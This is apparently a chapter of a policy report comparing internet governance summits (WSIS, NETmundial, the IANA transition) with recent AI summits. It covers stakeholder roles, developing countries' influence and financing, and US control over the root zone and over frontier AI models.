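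NETmundial's statement was not binding, but some of its requests were later met. It urged the UN to extend the Internet Governance Forum's mandate beyond five-year terms, and the General Assembly made the mandate permanent in 2025, though others had also campaigned for this. Funding was promised sooner, when the head of the Canadian domain registry announced in São Paulo that a group of donors would give the forum at least $100,000 a year (Ermert, 2014, *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*). The statement listed net neutrality only as a point for further discussion.

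A follow-up meeting, NETmundial+10, took place in São Paulo in April 2024. EFF, an American digital rights group, counted 400 registered participants from 60 countries, about a third of the 2014 attendance. NETmundial+10 (2024) drew on 154 written contributions and set out guidelines for running multistakeholder processes. In February 2026, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommended the guidelines as a source of lessons for the AI summits.

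### The sounding board of 2025

For the 2025 WSIS review, the diplomats leading the negotiations set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board to reach people outside government. The board advised, while governments negotiated and adopted the text themselves, so no delegation had to accept wording that a mixed committee had written overnight, as India had faced in São Paulo.

CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that organisations that help to run the internet praised the board. Their approval is not surprising, because they had obtained the main things they wanted from the review, including the permanent forum. They did not name any passage that the board had changed. An organiser who copies the board should therefore publish the board's advice and explain what happened to it, so that outsiders can judge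 whether it made a difference.

### Companies and civil society at the AI summits

Companies had a place in the AI summits from the beginning. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) describes Bletchley and Seoul as small meetings where technology companies and rich countries' governments were "conspicuously overrepresented". In Seoul the companies also made their own commitments, which no campaign group had the power to do.

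Later hosts involved civil society more. France set up a steering committee and working groups with members from outside government, and India held working groups beforehand and opened its event to the public. But *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found little connection between these discussions and the decisions. The organisers in New Delhi did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Modi also posed for photographs holding hands with the heads of AI companies. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues were themselves participants, and organised a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people.

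The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, went further at its June 2026 summit in Évian. As chair, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call the invitation unprecedented. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, points to an earlier case in 2011, when the leaders met internet executives at Deauville, also under French chairmanship.

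Two weeks after Évian, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. According to Tanner and colleagues, its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and industry executives, among them Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Companies can do a great deal to help connect them, though some of the companies represented also sell the chips and computing services that new users would need.

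Who is invited to a summit can affect what it discusses as well as how its texts are worded. The UN's Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents were not a representative sample, but a safety summit that excludes civil society may lose some of its strongest supporters.

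### Regulated companies as authors of the rules

Brazil's worry about Microsoft in 2005 applies more strongly to AI, because an agreement on frontier models would directly restrict a handful of companies. Events at NETmundial support the worry. ICANN weakened a passage about its own powers there, and Jeremy Malcolm, a lawyer whom Ermert quotes, found that industry lobbyists could still dictate wording once the text moved to small drafting groups. The United States did much the same with surveillance, so the problem extends to any participant whose conduct is at issue. The evidence from Évian is weaker. The leaders' texts left out the G7's own framework for companies to report on their AI systems, but no evidence links that omission to the lunch.

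The usual reply is that governments need the companies because nobody else understands the technology. Kirton argues that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in their cybersecurity, shocked them all. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that outsiders see little of how the leading laboratories manage risk internally, beyond what they choose to publish. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, the think tank that published the summary.)

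This is a good reason to question companies closely, but a poor reason to let them edit the rules. The knowledge outsiders lack is mostly factual, such as what a model can do and which safeguards have failed. Companies can supply it as advisers, and independent researchers and government testers can check some of it. WSIS had a workable rule for this, which let observers speak on matters where they had special competence but did not let them negotiate. Civil society groups need the same access, partly because they may notice what companies leave out of their evidence.

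When companies comment on a draft, the organisers should publish their proposed changes under their names. At NETmundial, observers could watch the late edits, and researchers could later say who had asked for them. But publishing names might make companies less open with governments, which depend on companies' consent where no law compels disclosure. America's AI safety institute, for example, tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with the companies.

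## Making developing countries' participation count

A UN summit gives every government a seat, so developing countries don't need the special rules that companies and civil society needed to take part in WSIS. But a government with a seat may have no influence on the text, and one that gets its wording included may never receive any money. Organisers tend to quote the number of countries present, which measures only attendance.

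### Who came to WSIS

Most African governments attended the summit meetings. Souter (2007), in *Whose Summit?*, a study for the civil society network APC, found that 48 of the continent's 54 countries had official delegations in Geneva in December 2003. Three of them sent more than sixty people. But ten to fifteen African countries missed each preparatory meeting, where diplomats negotiated the texts that leaders later signed.

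The study's lists of participants show how far attendance fell between summits:

| Country | Geneva summit, 2003 | Preparatory meeting, February 2005 | Tunis summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 39 | 19 | 60 |
| South Africa | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Sudan | 25 | 4 | 78 |
| Tanzania | 32 | 6 | 50 |
| Togo | 7 | 1 | 43 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 12 | 33 |
| United States | 66 | 20 | 130 |
| All countries | 3,676 | 901 | 4,450 |

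At the February 2005 meeting, governments settled the dispute over money for development, the issue that mattered most to the poorest countries. Togo sent one person to that meeting and 43 to the Tunis summit.

The make-up of the delegations mattered too. Diplomats did most of the negotiating, and many of the other delegates came from communications ministries, regulators and the old state telephone companies. Few came from ministries that dealt with health, schools or poverty. India's telecommunications department invited other ministries to take part, but the development ministries ignored the invitation. People Souter interviewed said these delegations talked easily about what technology could do but had much less to say about the problems it was supposed to solve.

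Even so, developing countries played a stronger role at WSIS than in the ITU's technical committees or the World Trade Organization. Summits work by consensus, which gives small states more weight, and they demand less technical knowledge. Rich countries also considered WSIS unimportant and sent less senior people, except when the talks turned to money or control of the internet. Developing countries therefore had less influence on those two subjects than on the rest of the agenda.

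### What they got into the text

Influence over the wording was less evenly spread than attendance. Roughly half of the 40 members of the Working Group on Internet Governance came from developing countries, seven of them from Africa, and the group's definition of internet governance went into the Tunis Agenda. But in the negotiations that followed, a few large countries did most of the talking. Souter names China, Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, which had big markets, attracted investment with little trouble and could afford expert delegations.

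The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, instead wanted help paying for networks. Several of their delegates told Souter that the quarrel with the United States had got in the way of smaller gains they sought in the same debate, and one called the larger countries "the ultras". When a few powerful developing countries speak for all of them, a host may satisfy those few and still offer the others nothing they asked for.

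Small countries did best when they asked for something specific. Bangladesh coordinated some of the poorest countries' proposals and, late in the talks, added a passage encouraging cheaper rates for connecting their networks to the rest of the internet. Of the study's five countries, Souter credits only Bangladesh with an addition of this kind. The African governments' joint list, by contrast, had 21 priorities, which gave other negotiators little idea of what Africa most wanted.

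The timing of the regional conferences also put African governments at a disadvantage. Africa held its conference in Bamako, Mali, in May 2002, before the first preparatory meeting. Domain names became a major issue only at the last regional conference, in Beirut in February 2003, so African governments had no chance to work out a position on them at a regional conference in that phase.

Kenya's experience suggests that a country can benefit from a summit even if it changes little in the text. Kenyan delegates returned from Bamako aware that they had been badly prepared. Civil society groups then formed a caucus, one of their representatives joined the official team, and the vice-president led a large mixed delegation to Geneva. Before the second phase, the government set up a national task force, and coordination between ministries improved. But Kenya still tended to react to other countries'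 drafts.

### The Digital Solidarity Fund

In February 2003, Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed a worldwide fund to pay for technology in poor countries, according to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*.

Donor governments objected to a separate digital solidarity fund because it fell outside the Monterrey Consensus, the agreement on financing development that they had reached with developing countries a year earlier. They also believed that private companies were already paying for telephone networks, and that the fund would take money from water, health and education. Japan and the European Union resisted every mention of it. Isis Women's *Digital solidarity fund on hold till 2005* reports that the EU gave way on 9 December 2003, the day before the Geneva summit opened, once the text described the fund as "voluntary". Governments then left the decision to a task force.

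Wade did not wait for it, and on the last day of the summit he founded the fund with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the province of Turin. Geneva, Lyon and Senegal together contributed about €1 million. The fund formally opened in March 2005 as a foundation under Swiss law.

The fund's promoters planned to raise money through what they called the Geneva Principle. A public authority that joined would put a "digital solidarity clause" in its calls for bids for computer equipment and services, requiring the winning supplier to pay 1 percent of the contract's value to the fund out of its profit. Suppliers could raise their bids to cover the charge. The city of Geneva applied the clause from January 2005, and the Swiss town of Delémont promised to do the same. The fund reserved 60 percent of its resources for the least developed countries, 30 percent for other developing countries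 and 10 percent for richer and transition economies, as UN News (2005) reported.

Most of the early money came as gifts, many of them from Africa. Nigeria gave €500,000 and Algeria promised $500,000. Kenya, Morocco and Equatorial Guinea pledged €300,000 each. The French government and the city of Paris also contributed €300,000 each. By October 2005 the fund had received more than €5 million, according to ITU.

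The fund then seems to have raised very little. In *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, Kapya and Jaston (2017) estimate its total income at $6.4 million, not much more than it had in 2005. Its office closed on 26 January 2009. Kapya and Jaston blame its failure on the voluntary charge and on the absence of most rich countries, which buy most of the world's computer equipment. The charge would have raised $6.4 million from public orders of $640 million, so even a few large national governments could have kept the fund going.

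Senegal had therefore won recognition for the fund in paragraph 28 of the Tunis Agenda, which welcomes it as an "innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature". But the paragraph did not oblige anyone to pay, and most of the governments that had insisted on the word "voluntary" chose not to contribute.

### The bargain of February 2005

The official Task Force on Financial Mechanisms (2005) worked under the UN Development Programme and reported in January 2005. Its members included ministers, aid officials, Vodafone and APC. The stand-in for Senegal's minister was the deputy manager of the fund the task force had to assess.

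The report partly supported the donors. Private investors had put tens of billions of dollars into telecommunications in developing countries, and more than a billion people had gained access to telephones, computers or the internet in about fifteen years. But donors and development banks had cut their own spending on networks since the late 1990s, and in some places neither companies nor the local government could pay. The task force cited the thinly populated parts of Africa and small island states as examples.

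This gave the two sides something to trade. At a regional conference in Accra, donors offered an African infrastructure initiative backed by the World Bank and the European Union. ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* describes the compromise that Ghana and the EU then worked out, in which governments would merely "welcome" the voluntary fund. African governments accepted, and the subject hardly came up in the rest of the talks.

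Souter thinks this deal was more important than many observers realised, because donors had admitted that private money would not reach everyone. But GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* cites a study which found that only about 1 percent of the development banks' commitments to low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2016, or about $5 billion, went to projects mainly about information technology. Spending has grown since then. The World Bank has committed $25 billion to connecting Africa by 2030, and a partnership it set up in 2017 has raised $50 million from donors for advice and research. However, the ITU estimated in 2020 that bringing broadband to everyone by 2030 would cost about $428 billion, and GISWatch concludes that all the promises together fall far short.

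### The financing task force of 2025

The WSIS review of December 2025 called for another study of how to pay for digital development in developing countries. Paragraph 67, which ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* reproduces, invites the ITU and other UN agencies to set up an internal task force to assess the gaps, recommend ways to strengthen funding and monitor what governments and others have promised. The task force must work "within existing resources" and report in 2027 to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

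Kamau reports in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* that Mactar Seck of the UN Economic Commission for Africa said the 2025 text "fully incorporates African priorities". Kenya's and Albania's ambassadors had led the negotiations, so African governments were well placed to influence the wording. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group that has followed WSIS for twenty years, was critical. In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, it called the task force an attempt "to find out what we already know" and argued that poor countries need public money because private investors avoid places where risks are high and returns are low.

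Both may be right, since Seck was talking about the text and IT for Change about the money. The new task force is also in a weaker position than its predecessor. The 2004 task force included outsiders, and it reported weeks before a negotiation that donors wanted to settle. The 2025 one consists of UN agencies, and the next full review of WSIS is not due until 2035.

### Who applies to ICANN

ICANN's attempts to attract applicants from poorer countries allow a more exact test, because it has run the same exercise twice at different prices. In 2012 it invited applications for new top-level domains, charging $185,000 per application. ICANN noted at the time that successful applications from Africa and Latin America would create the first generic domains (those that do not belong to a country) from either region.

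A support scheme offered a discount to applicants who could not afford the fee, but only three applied for it. Only the DotKids Foundation, which wanted to run .kids, qualified, and it paid a reduced fee of $47,000. A panel turned down the other two in March 2013.

ICANN offered applicants more help in the 2026 round. The fee rose to $227,000, but supported applicants get 75 to 85 percent off, so they pay between $34,000 and $57,000. They also get training, volunteer advisers, lower fees later on and a credit for bidding against rivals. Domain Brief's *56 bewilligte Unterstützungsanträge, 2012 war es einer* (2026) reports that 78 organisations applied for support and 56 qualified. Another 99 started an application but never submitted it.

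The regional totals barely shifted towards poorer countries. The 2026 figures below come from an ICANN announcement of 7 October, as quoted in CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026).

| Region | Applications, 2012 | Applications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 911 | 864 |
| Europe | 675 | 506 |
| Asia-Pacific | 303 | 218 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 11 |
| Africa | 17 | 16 |
| Total | 1,930 | 1,615 |

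Africa's share rose from 0.9 to 1 percent, and Latin America's fell. Applicants in the Asia-Pacific region, which includes rich countries such as Australia, received 30 of the 56 approvals, and North American applicants received 14, according to Domain Incite, a news site on the domain name industry. African applicants received seven. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) also lists seven African applicants in the main round, but it does not show whether they are the same seven.

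The scheme was better than the one in 2012, and without it the African figure might have been even lower. But a discount of three-quarters or more did not bring many applications from Africa or Latin America, so the fee can't have been the only obstacle. The ninety-nine abandoned requests for support suggest that the paperwork was another. Applicants also have to expect enough customers to keep a domain running for years, and a discount on the application does little to change that.

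In a later blog post, Souter described a similar pattern among governments. Many developing countries had joined ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, but membership did not make them prominent in its debates. He argued that paying for people to attend meetings is not enough, because a delegate also needs ministries that talk to each other and staff at home who understand the subject.

### Developing countries at the AI meetings

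More developing countries have attended the AI summits as the guest lists have grown since Bletchley Park, and other AI forums have included them too. France included Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya in discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026. The presidents of Nigeria, Namibia and Togo are among the heads of state and government on the ITU's new AI commission. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue with Estonia's, and the members of the UN Scientific Panel come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, is one of the panel's two chairs.

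The number of meetings makes it harder for developing countries to take part. Tanner and colleagues list a G7 summit, an American-led summit on supply chains, the Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit, the yearly WSIS Forum and a world conference in Shanghai, all between mid-June and late July 2026. Three of them overlapped in Geneva in the same week. A large foreign ministry can staff all of these, but a small one has to choose. Souter had already warned that the growing number of forums on information technology was demanding for rich countries and much more so for poor ones.

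Resources are distributed far less evenly than attendance. According to the UN Scientific Panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. All other countries, rich or poor, share the remaining 10 percent or so. The panel also argued that access to the technology is only part of the gap, because countries also need engineers, infrastructure and capable regulators to influence how AI develops.

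Much of the practical help on offer comes from the United States and China. In June 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The State Department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. China has promoted WAICO as a way to spread the benefits of AI. A country that accepts help from either power has a reason to avoid offending that power in safety negotiations.

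### What the Global Dialogue's consultation found

In the consultation before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Many of the people who ranked safety first were probably from developing countries. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Where these respondents came from is an inference, because the published summaries don't break down the answers by region and type of respondent together. But the figures don't support a simple division between poor countries wanting access and rich countries wanting safety, and a government's priorities may differ from those of the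 groups that represent its citizens.

The governments' ranking also has limits. It groups rich and poor states together, and a ministry may put capacity-building first because it would receive the money. Governments that ranked safety second do not necessarily oppose it.

### Does linking safety to access help?

Hosts could conclude from this that developing countries will support safety measures only if a summit also offers them access to the technology. But they could also conclude that every subject added to the agenda leaves less time and less room in the text for safety.

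The 2005 bargain is the best evidence for making developing countries an offer. African governments dropped a demand that had nearly prevented agreement at Geneva, in return for much less than they had asked for. It helped that donors made the offer before the final round of talks and through institutions that already had money.

The Global Dialogue provides some evidence that a forum with a wider agenda can still address safety. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. People who discussed the event with Tanner and colleagues said that the Scientific Panel's report had taken the UN's work beyond capacity-building and into safety and security. Several also described the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the "Global South" to influence AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract.

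The evidence for dilution comes mainly from the AI summits. The many signatures in New Delhi don't show that access wins support for safety, since the declaration asked for little on safety. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argue that the UN assumed more access to AI is always good, and that by putting opportunities ahead of safety it avoided asking which companies benefit when a risky technology spreads. They note that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance hardly came up.

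So far the AI summits have put access and safety in the same declarations without making either depend on the other. This makes dilution likely, because a government can sign because of the part it likes. Organisers would learn more about what developing countries will support if a summit offered help that is also a safety measure. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes one such proposal, which Costa Rica made in Geneva. Under it, interested countries would agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages. Chatham House adds that common tests would save developers in poorer countries from paying for certification several times.

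Costa Rica's plan would cost little compared with data centres, and a government that takes part gains staff who can judge the AI systems its own hospitals and banks buy. The plan would not satisfy countries that want computing power. The host would have to find donors for them, and the record of the Digital Solidarity Fund suggests getting donors' names and the amounts they will give before anyone agrees on the wording. For the Geneva summit in June 2027, the host would need those commitments by early spring, and small delegations would need funding to attend the drafting meetings as well as the summit.

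## Bargaining over a power that one state holds

At WSIS, the main grievance of Brazil, China and the other large developing countries was that the United States had to approve every change to the internet's root zone. Washington gave up that power in 2016, but outside the UN and on condition that no other government took its place. The dispute is a complete example of governments bargaining over a power that one state held and others wanted to share. Frontier AI raises a similar problem. American companies run most of the leading models, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of them.

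### Deadlock in Geneva

In 2003 some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to supervise domain names. Others, led by the United States with the EU's support, wanted to leave them to ICANN. The summit worked by consensus, so neither side could win by a vote.

Negotiators compromised in the Geneva Declaration by calling for internet management that is "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the "full involvement" of governments, companies and civil society. Governments that wanted a UN role could point to "multilateral", and ICANN's supporters could point to "full involvement". The negotiators then referred the dispute to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, whose working group was to report in time for the Tunis summit.

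The postponement suited Washington because the root zone stayed as it was while the group worked. But it also gave the critics their first official process with a deadline and American control on its agenda.

### The working group's four models

Annan's 40 appointees met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005, under his adviser Nitin Desai. They served in a personal capacity, so officials could try out ideas their ministries had not approved. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* (2025) covers a reunion where former members described how they worked. Frank March, the secretary, drafted text as people spoke, read it back to them and changed whatever they rejected. Jovan Kurbalija, a member, contrasted this with later consultations, where he said contributions vanish into a "governance Bermuda Triangle".

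Because the group defined internet governance broadly, countries with different complaints all had something to ask for in the bargaining. William Drake, another member, credits the group with establishing that governance does not mean government control.

On the root zone, the Working Group on Internet Governance agreed that "No single Government should have a pre-eminent role". It could not agree on what should replace the American role, and offered governments four models.

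| Model | New body | Who would supervise the root zone | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council linked to the UN | The council, which would take over the US Commerce Department's functions | Advisers |
| 2 | None, apart from an open forum | No new supervisor; governments might get a stronger advisory committee at ICANN | Equal participants in the forum |
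| 3 | An International Internet Council | The council, for issues that involve national interests | Advisers |
| 4 | A government-led policy council, a reformed ICANN linked to the UN, and a forum | A committee that the policy council would appoint | Observers in the council, leaders of the reformed ICANN (companies), equals in the forum |

All four models were compatible with an open forum, which the group recommended outright and which became the IGF. Offering several models kept the group together, but it weakened the report as a basis for negotiation because Washington needed only one model it could accept, and the second left the US role unchanged.

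The US government had also declared its position on the root zone before anyone could use the report. CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* notes that the report came out just after the US statement of 30 June 2005.

### The EU changes its position

The last full preparatory meeting before Tunis took place in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 2005. According to a summary on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, it drew 1,047 delegates from 152 states and the European Commission. Brazil's delegation complained that "only one nation decides for all of us".

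On 28 September a British delegate, speaking for the EU, proposed a "new cooperation model". ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005) calls the proposal a radical shift away from the American camp. The model would have included a forum, an arbitration service and procedures for changing the root zone file, according to The Register's *EU deal threatens end to US dominance of internet* (2005). Governments would have dealt mainly with questions of principle and stayed out of daily operations.

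The EU had several reasons for moving. In Newswatch's *EU Tries to Unblock Internet Impasse* (2005), delegates said that unease about American policy, including the war in Iraq, had affected the talks. Washington had also weakened its case that August, when the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography after complaints from American conservative groups. With the two camps deadlocked, the EU also saw room for a compromise proposal.

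How far the proposal went is disputed. Hendon, who recalls presenting it, argues in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that it had already moved well away from oversight, in the hope that every UN member could accept it. But it would still have given other governments a say over the root zone file, something the United States had ruled out three months earlier. The Americans rejected it, and the meeting ended without agreement.

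If the talks collapsed in Tunis as well, the United States would keep control of the root zone and its critics would gain nothing. The Americans could therefore tolerate being isolated, as long as their allies did not build an alternative without them.

### The letter to Jack Straw

On 7 November 2005, nine days before the Tunis summit opened, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary of Britain, which then held the EU presidency. They described the existing arrangements as "of paramount importance to the United States", objected to "burdensome" intergovernmental control, and asked the EU to reconsider.

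In the letter, Rice and Gutierrez also repeated Washington's offer to address other countries' "sovereignty concerns" about their national domains, such as .uk or .fr. For most governments, these were the most practical worries about American control, and the United States could address them without giving up the root zone.

McCarthy (2005) published the letter's full text after the summit in *Read the letter that won the internet governance battle*. He reported that European diplomats privately admitted its effect, and that the EU never raised its intergovernmental proposal again in the summit meetings. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) says only that the letter may have been instrumental. The diplomats were anonymous, and the EU had other reasons to compromise with a week left. Still, the timing fits, and nothing else in those weeks explains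 as well why the EU stopped raising its proposal.

### What each side got in Tunis

Masood Khan, a Pakistani ambassador, chaired the last negotiations, from 13 to 15 November. His committee started with nine competing proposals on future arrangements and met seven times in full session. WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) contains the bargain it reached:

- **Existing arrangements.** Governments recognised in paragraph 55 that these "have worked effectively", with the private sector leading daily operations.
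- **National domains.** Under paragraph 63, countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain.
- **Equal role.** In paragraphs 68 and 69, governments agreed that they should all have an equal role in international internet governance, and that they needed "enhanced cooperation" to carry it out.
- **The forum.** Paragraphs 72 to 77 create the IGF, with no oversight function and no part in technical operations.

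The United States kept control of the root zone, Brazil got the word "equal" into the text, and the EU got the forum it had proposed. The European Commission (2006) called the whole outcome a success for the EU.

An exception in paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda let every side claim to have won. Governments were to cooperate on public policy, "but not in the day-to-day technical and operational matters" that have no effect on policy. Nobody settled whether approving a change to the root zone was an operational matter or a policy one. Washington called it clerical, while Brazil considered it central to policy. Under paragraph 71, "relevant organizations" were to begin the cooperation, but they were not named, so one reader could take the phrase to mean ICANN and another the ITU.

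### Two working groups on two words

Secretary-General Annan was supposed to start the enhanced cooperation process by the end of March 2006. He asked Desai to consult governments, which disagreed about what they had promised. Supporters of the existing system argued that ICANN, the IGF and other bodies were already cooperating more closely. Opponents answered that none of those bodies put governments on an equal footing. In 2010 the ITU's members recorded that enhanced cooperation and the IGF were "two distinct processes", according to the ITU's *The Enhanced Cooperation Process*.

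India made the most concrete proposal in October 2011, when it called for a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies. The committee would have had 50 member states, met for two weeks a year and overseen the bodies that run the internet. The proposal alarmed companies and civil society groups, including many in India, and the General Assembly did not adopt it.

The UN then set up a working group under its Commission on Science and Technology for Development. It had 42 members, 22 of them from governments, and met four times between May 2013 and May 2014. Members collected views through a questionnaire and sorted the issues into categories, but could not agree on recommendations. They disagreed mainly about whether governments needed a new body.

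After the 2015 review of WSIS, the UN convened a second group under a Brazilian chair. It met from September 2016 to January 2018 and, like the first, failed to agree on recommendations, for much the same reason. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* points out that no text ever identified where a state could go, or what it could demand, if it thought others had denied it equality. UN members reaffirmed the commitment in 2024 and 2025 but created no institution for it.

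The vague wording saved the Tunis summit from failure and let governments reach worthwhile agreements on the IGF and national domains, but it did not narrow the disagreement. Both working groups had to begin with the question that negotiators had avoided in 2005, and by then no summit deadline was forcing anyone to answer it. When a host accepts a phrase like this, the text should at least name the organisation responsible and the date by which it must report.

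### Washington's offer of March 2014

Meanwhile, power over the root zone shifted by another route. Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 concerned surveillance by the US National Security Agency that did not depend on the root zone. But the United States had always argued that it was a trustworthy caretaker of the internet, and after Snowden many governments no longer accepted that.

The organisations that ran the internet's technical systems had been Washington's strongest supporters against a UN takeover, but they also changed their public position. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the main standards bodies and the five regional registries that hand out IP addresses met in Montevideo and called for ICANN and the IANA functions to become global sooner, with all governments and other groups taking part on an equal footing.

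On 14 March 2014 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the contract, announced that it intended to hand over its role. It asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan, which would have to:

- have broad support from the internet community;
- support and strengthen the multistakeholder model;
- keep the domain name system secure, stable and resilient;
- meet the needs of those who rely on the IANA functions; and
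- keep the internet open.

The agency also said it would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. That condition ruled out three of the four models the working group had proposed in 2005.

American officials presented the offer as the completion of an old plan. The Clinton administration, which set up the system in 1998, had said the government should withdraw by September 2000. That deadline passed, and in 2005 the Bush administration declared that the government would stay. But the original promise made it easier to describe the withdrawal as finishing a policy rather than giving in to Brazil or China.

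### The plan and the resistance in Congress

Three communities relied on the IANA functions: people concerned with domain names, organizations that distribute IP addresses, and engineers who write internet standards. Each community wrote a plan for its own part, and a coordinating group of 30 people combined the plans. ICANN sent the result to the NTIA on 10 March 2016, along with reforms to make ICANN more accountable.

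The plan abolished Washington's approval of changes rather than giving it to anybody else. ICANN would set up an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, to do the clerical work, and a committee of its customers would monitor the service. If the operator of .fr wanted to add a server, the request would go from ICANN's affiliate straight to Verisign. The address registries and the engineers would have agreements with ICANN that let them take their work elsewhere if ICANN performed badly.

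Many Republicans in Congress opposed the transfer. In December 2014, and again a year later, Congress barred the NTIA from spending money on giving up its role. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2015 to give Congress time to review any plan, but the Senate did not take it up. Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition in 2016, warning that Russia, China and Iran would gain power over what people could say online. Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, also opposed the transfer.

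Supporters replied that blocking the plan would help those same governments by supporting their claim that the internet needed rescuing from the United States. Google, Facebook and Twitter backed the plan. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the root zone file was probably not government property, so Congress did not have to approve its transfer.

At the end of September 2016, Congress passed a spending bill without renewing the ban. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas ruled against them on 30 September. The contract expired that night, and from 1 October the United States no longer had any say over changes to the root zone. The UN's second working group on enhanced cooperation was also holding its first meeting in Geneva on 30 September.

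In 2018 the NTIA, by then under President Trump, asked the public whether it should unwind the transfer. It took no action afterwards.

### Why Washington could let go

By 2016, the power the United States gave up was worth very little to it. The NTIA had never refused a country's routine change, as far as anyone has shown, and it couldn't have used the power against an enemy without encouraging other countries to set up a rival root. ICANN and Verisign also remained American organisations under American law.

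The United States also trusted the successor. ICANN had done the clerical work for eighteen years, and anyone could check whether the domain name system was still working. The councils that the working group proposed in 2005 had never operated, so governments would have had to trust an institution with no record.

Keeping the power had meanwhile become a diplomatic problem for the United States. It gave other governments a permanent argument for moving internet governance to the ITU, one they had pressed at a treaty conference in 2012. After Montevideo, the American government was defending its role on behalf of organisations that no longer wanted it to.

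The legal route was also simple because the government's role rested on contracts with fixed dates. It could let one expire and end its part in the other. A treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and the votes in Congress suggest it would have failed.

The demands governments made at WSIS contributed less directly to the end of American control over the internet's domain name system. They kept the issue on the international agenda for a decade, and without them there would have been less reason to fear a UN alternative. But every proposal for governments to share the power failed, and the United States gave it up only when it could choose the terms.

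### The US hold on frontier models

The American government has power over frontier AI models, though it owns none, because the leading developers are American companies and American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before they supply a technology to foreigners. Giving a foreign citizen access inside the United States can also count as an export under that law. Sharing the power would also go against declared policy. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

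In June 2026 Washington used the power within days of a model's release:

1. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.
2. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.
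3. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both models under export controls for all foreign persons, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.
4. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
5. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

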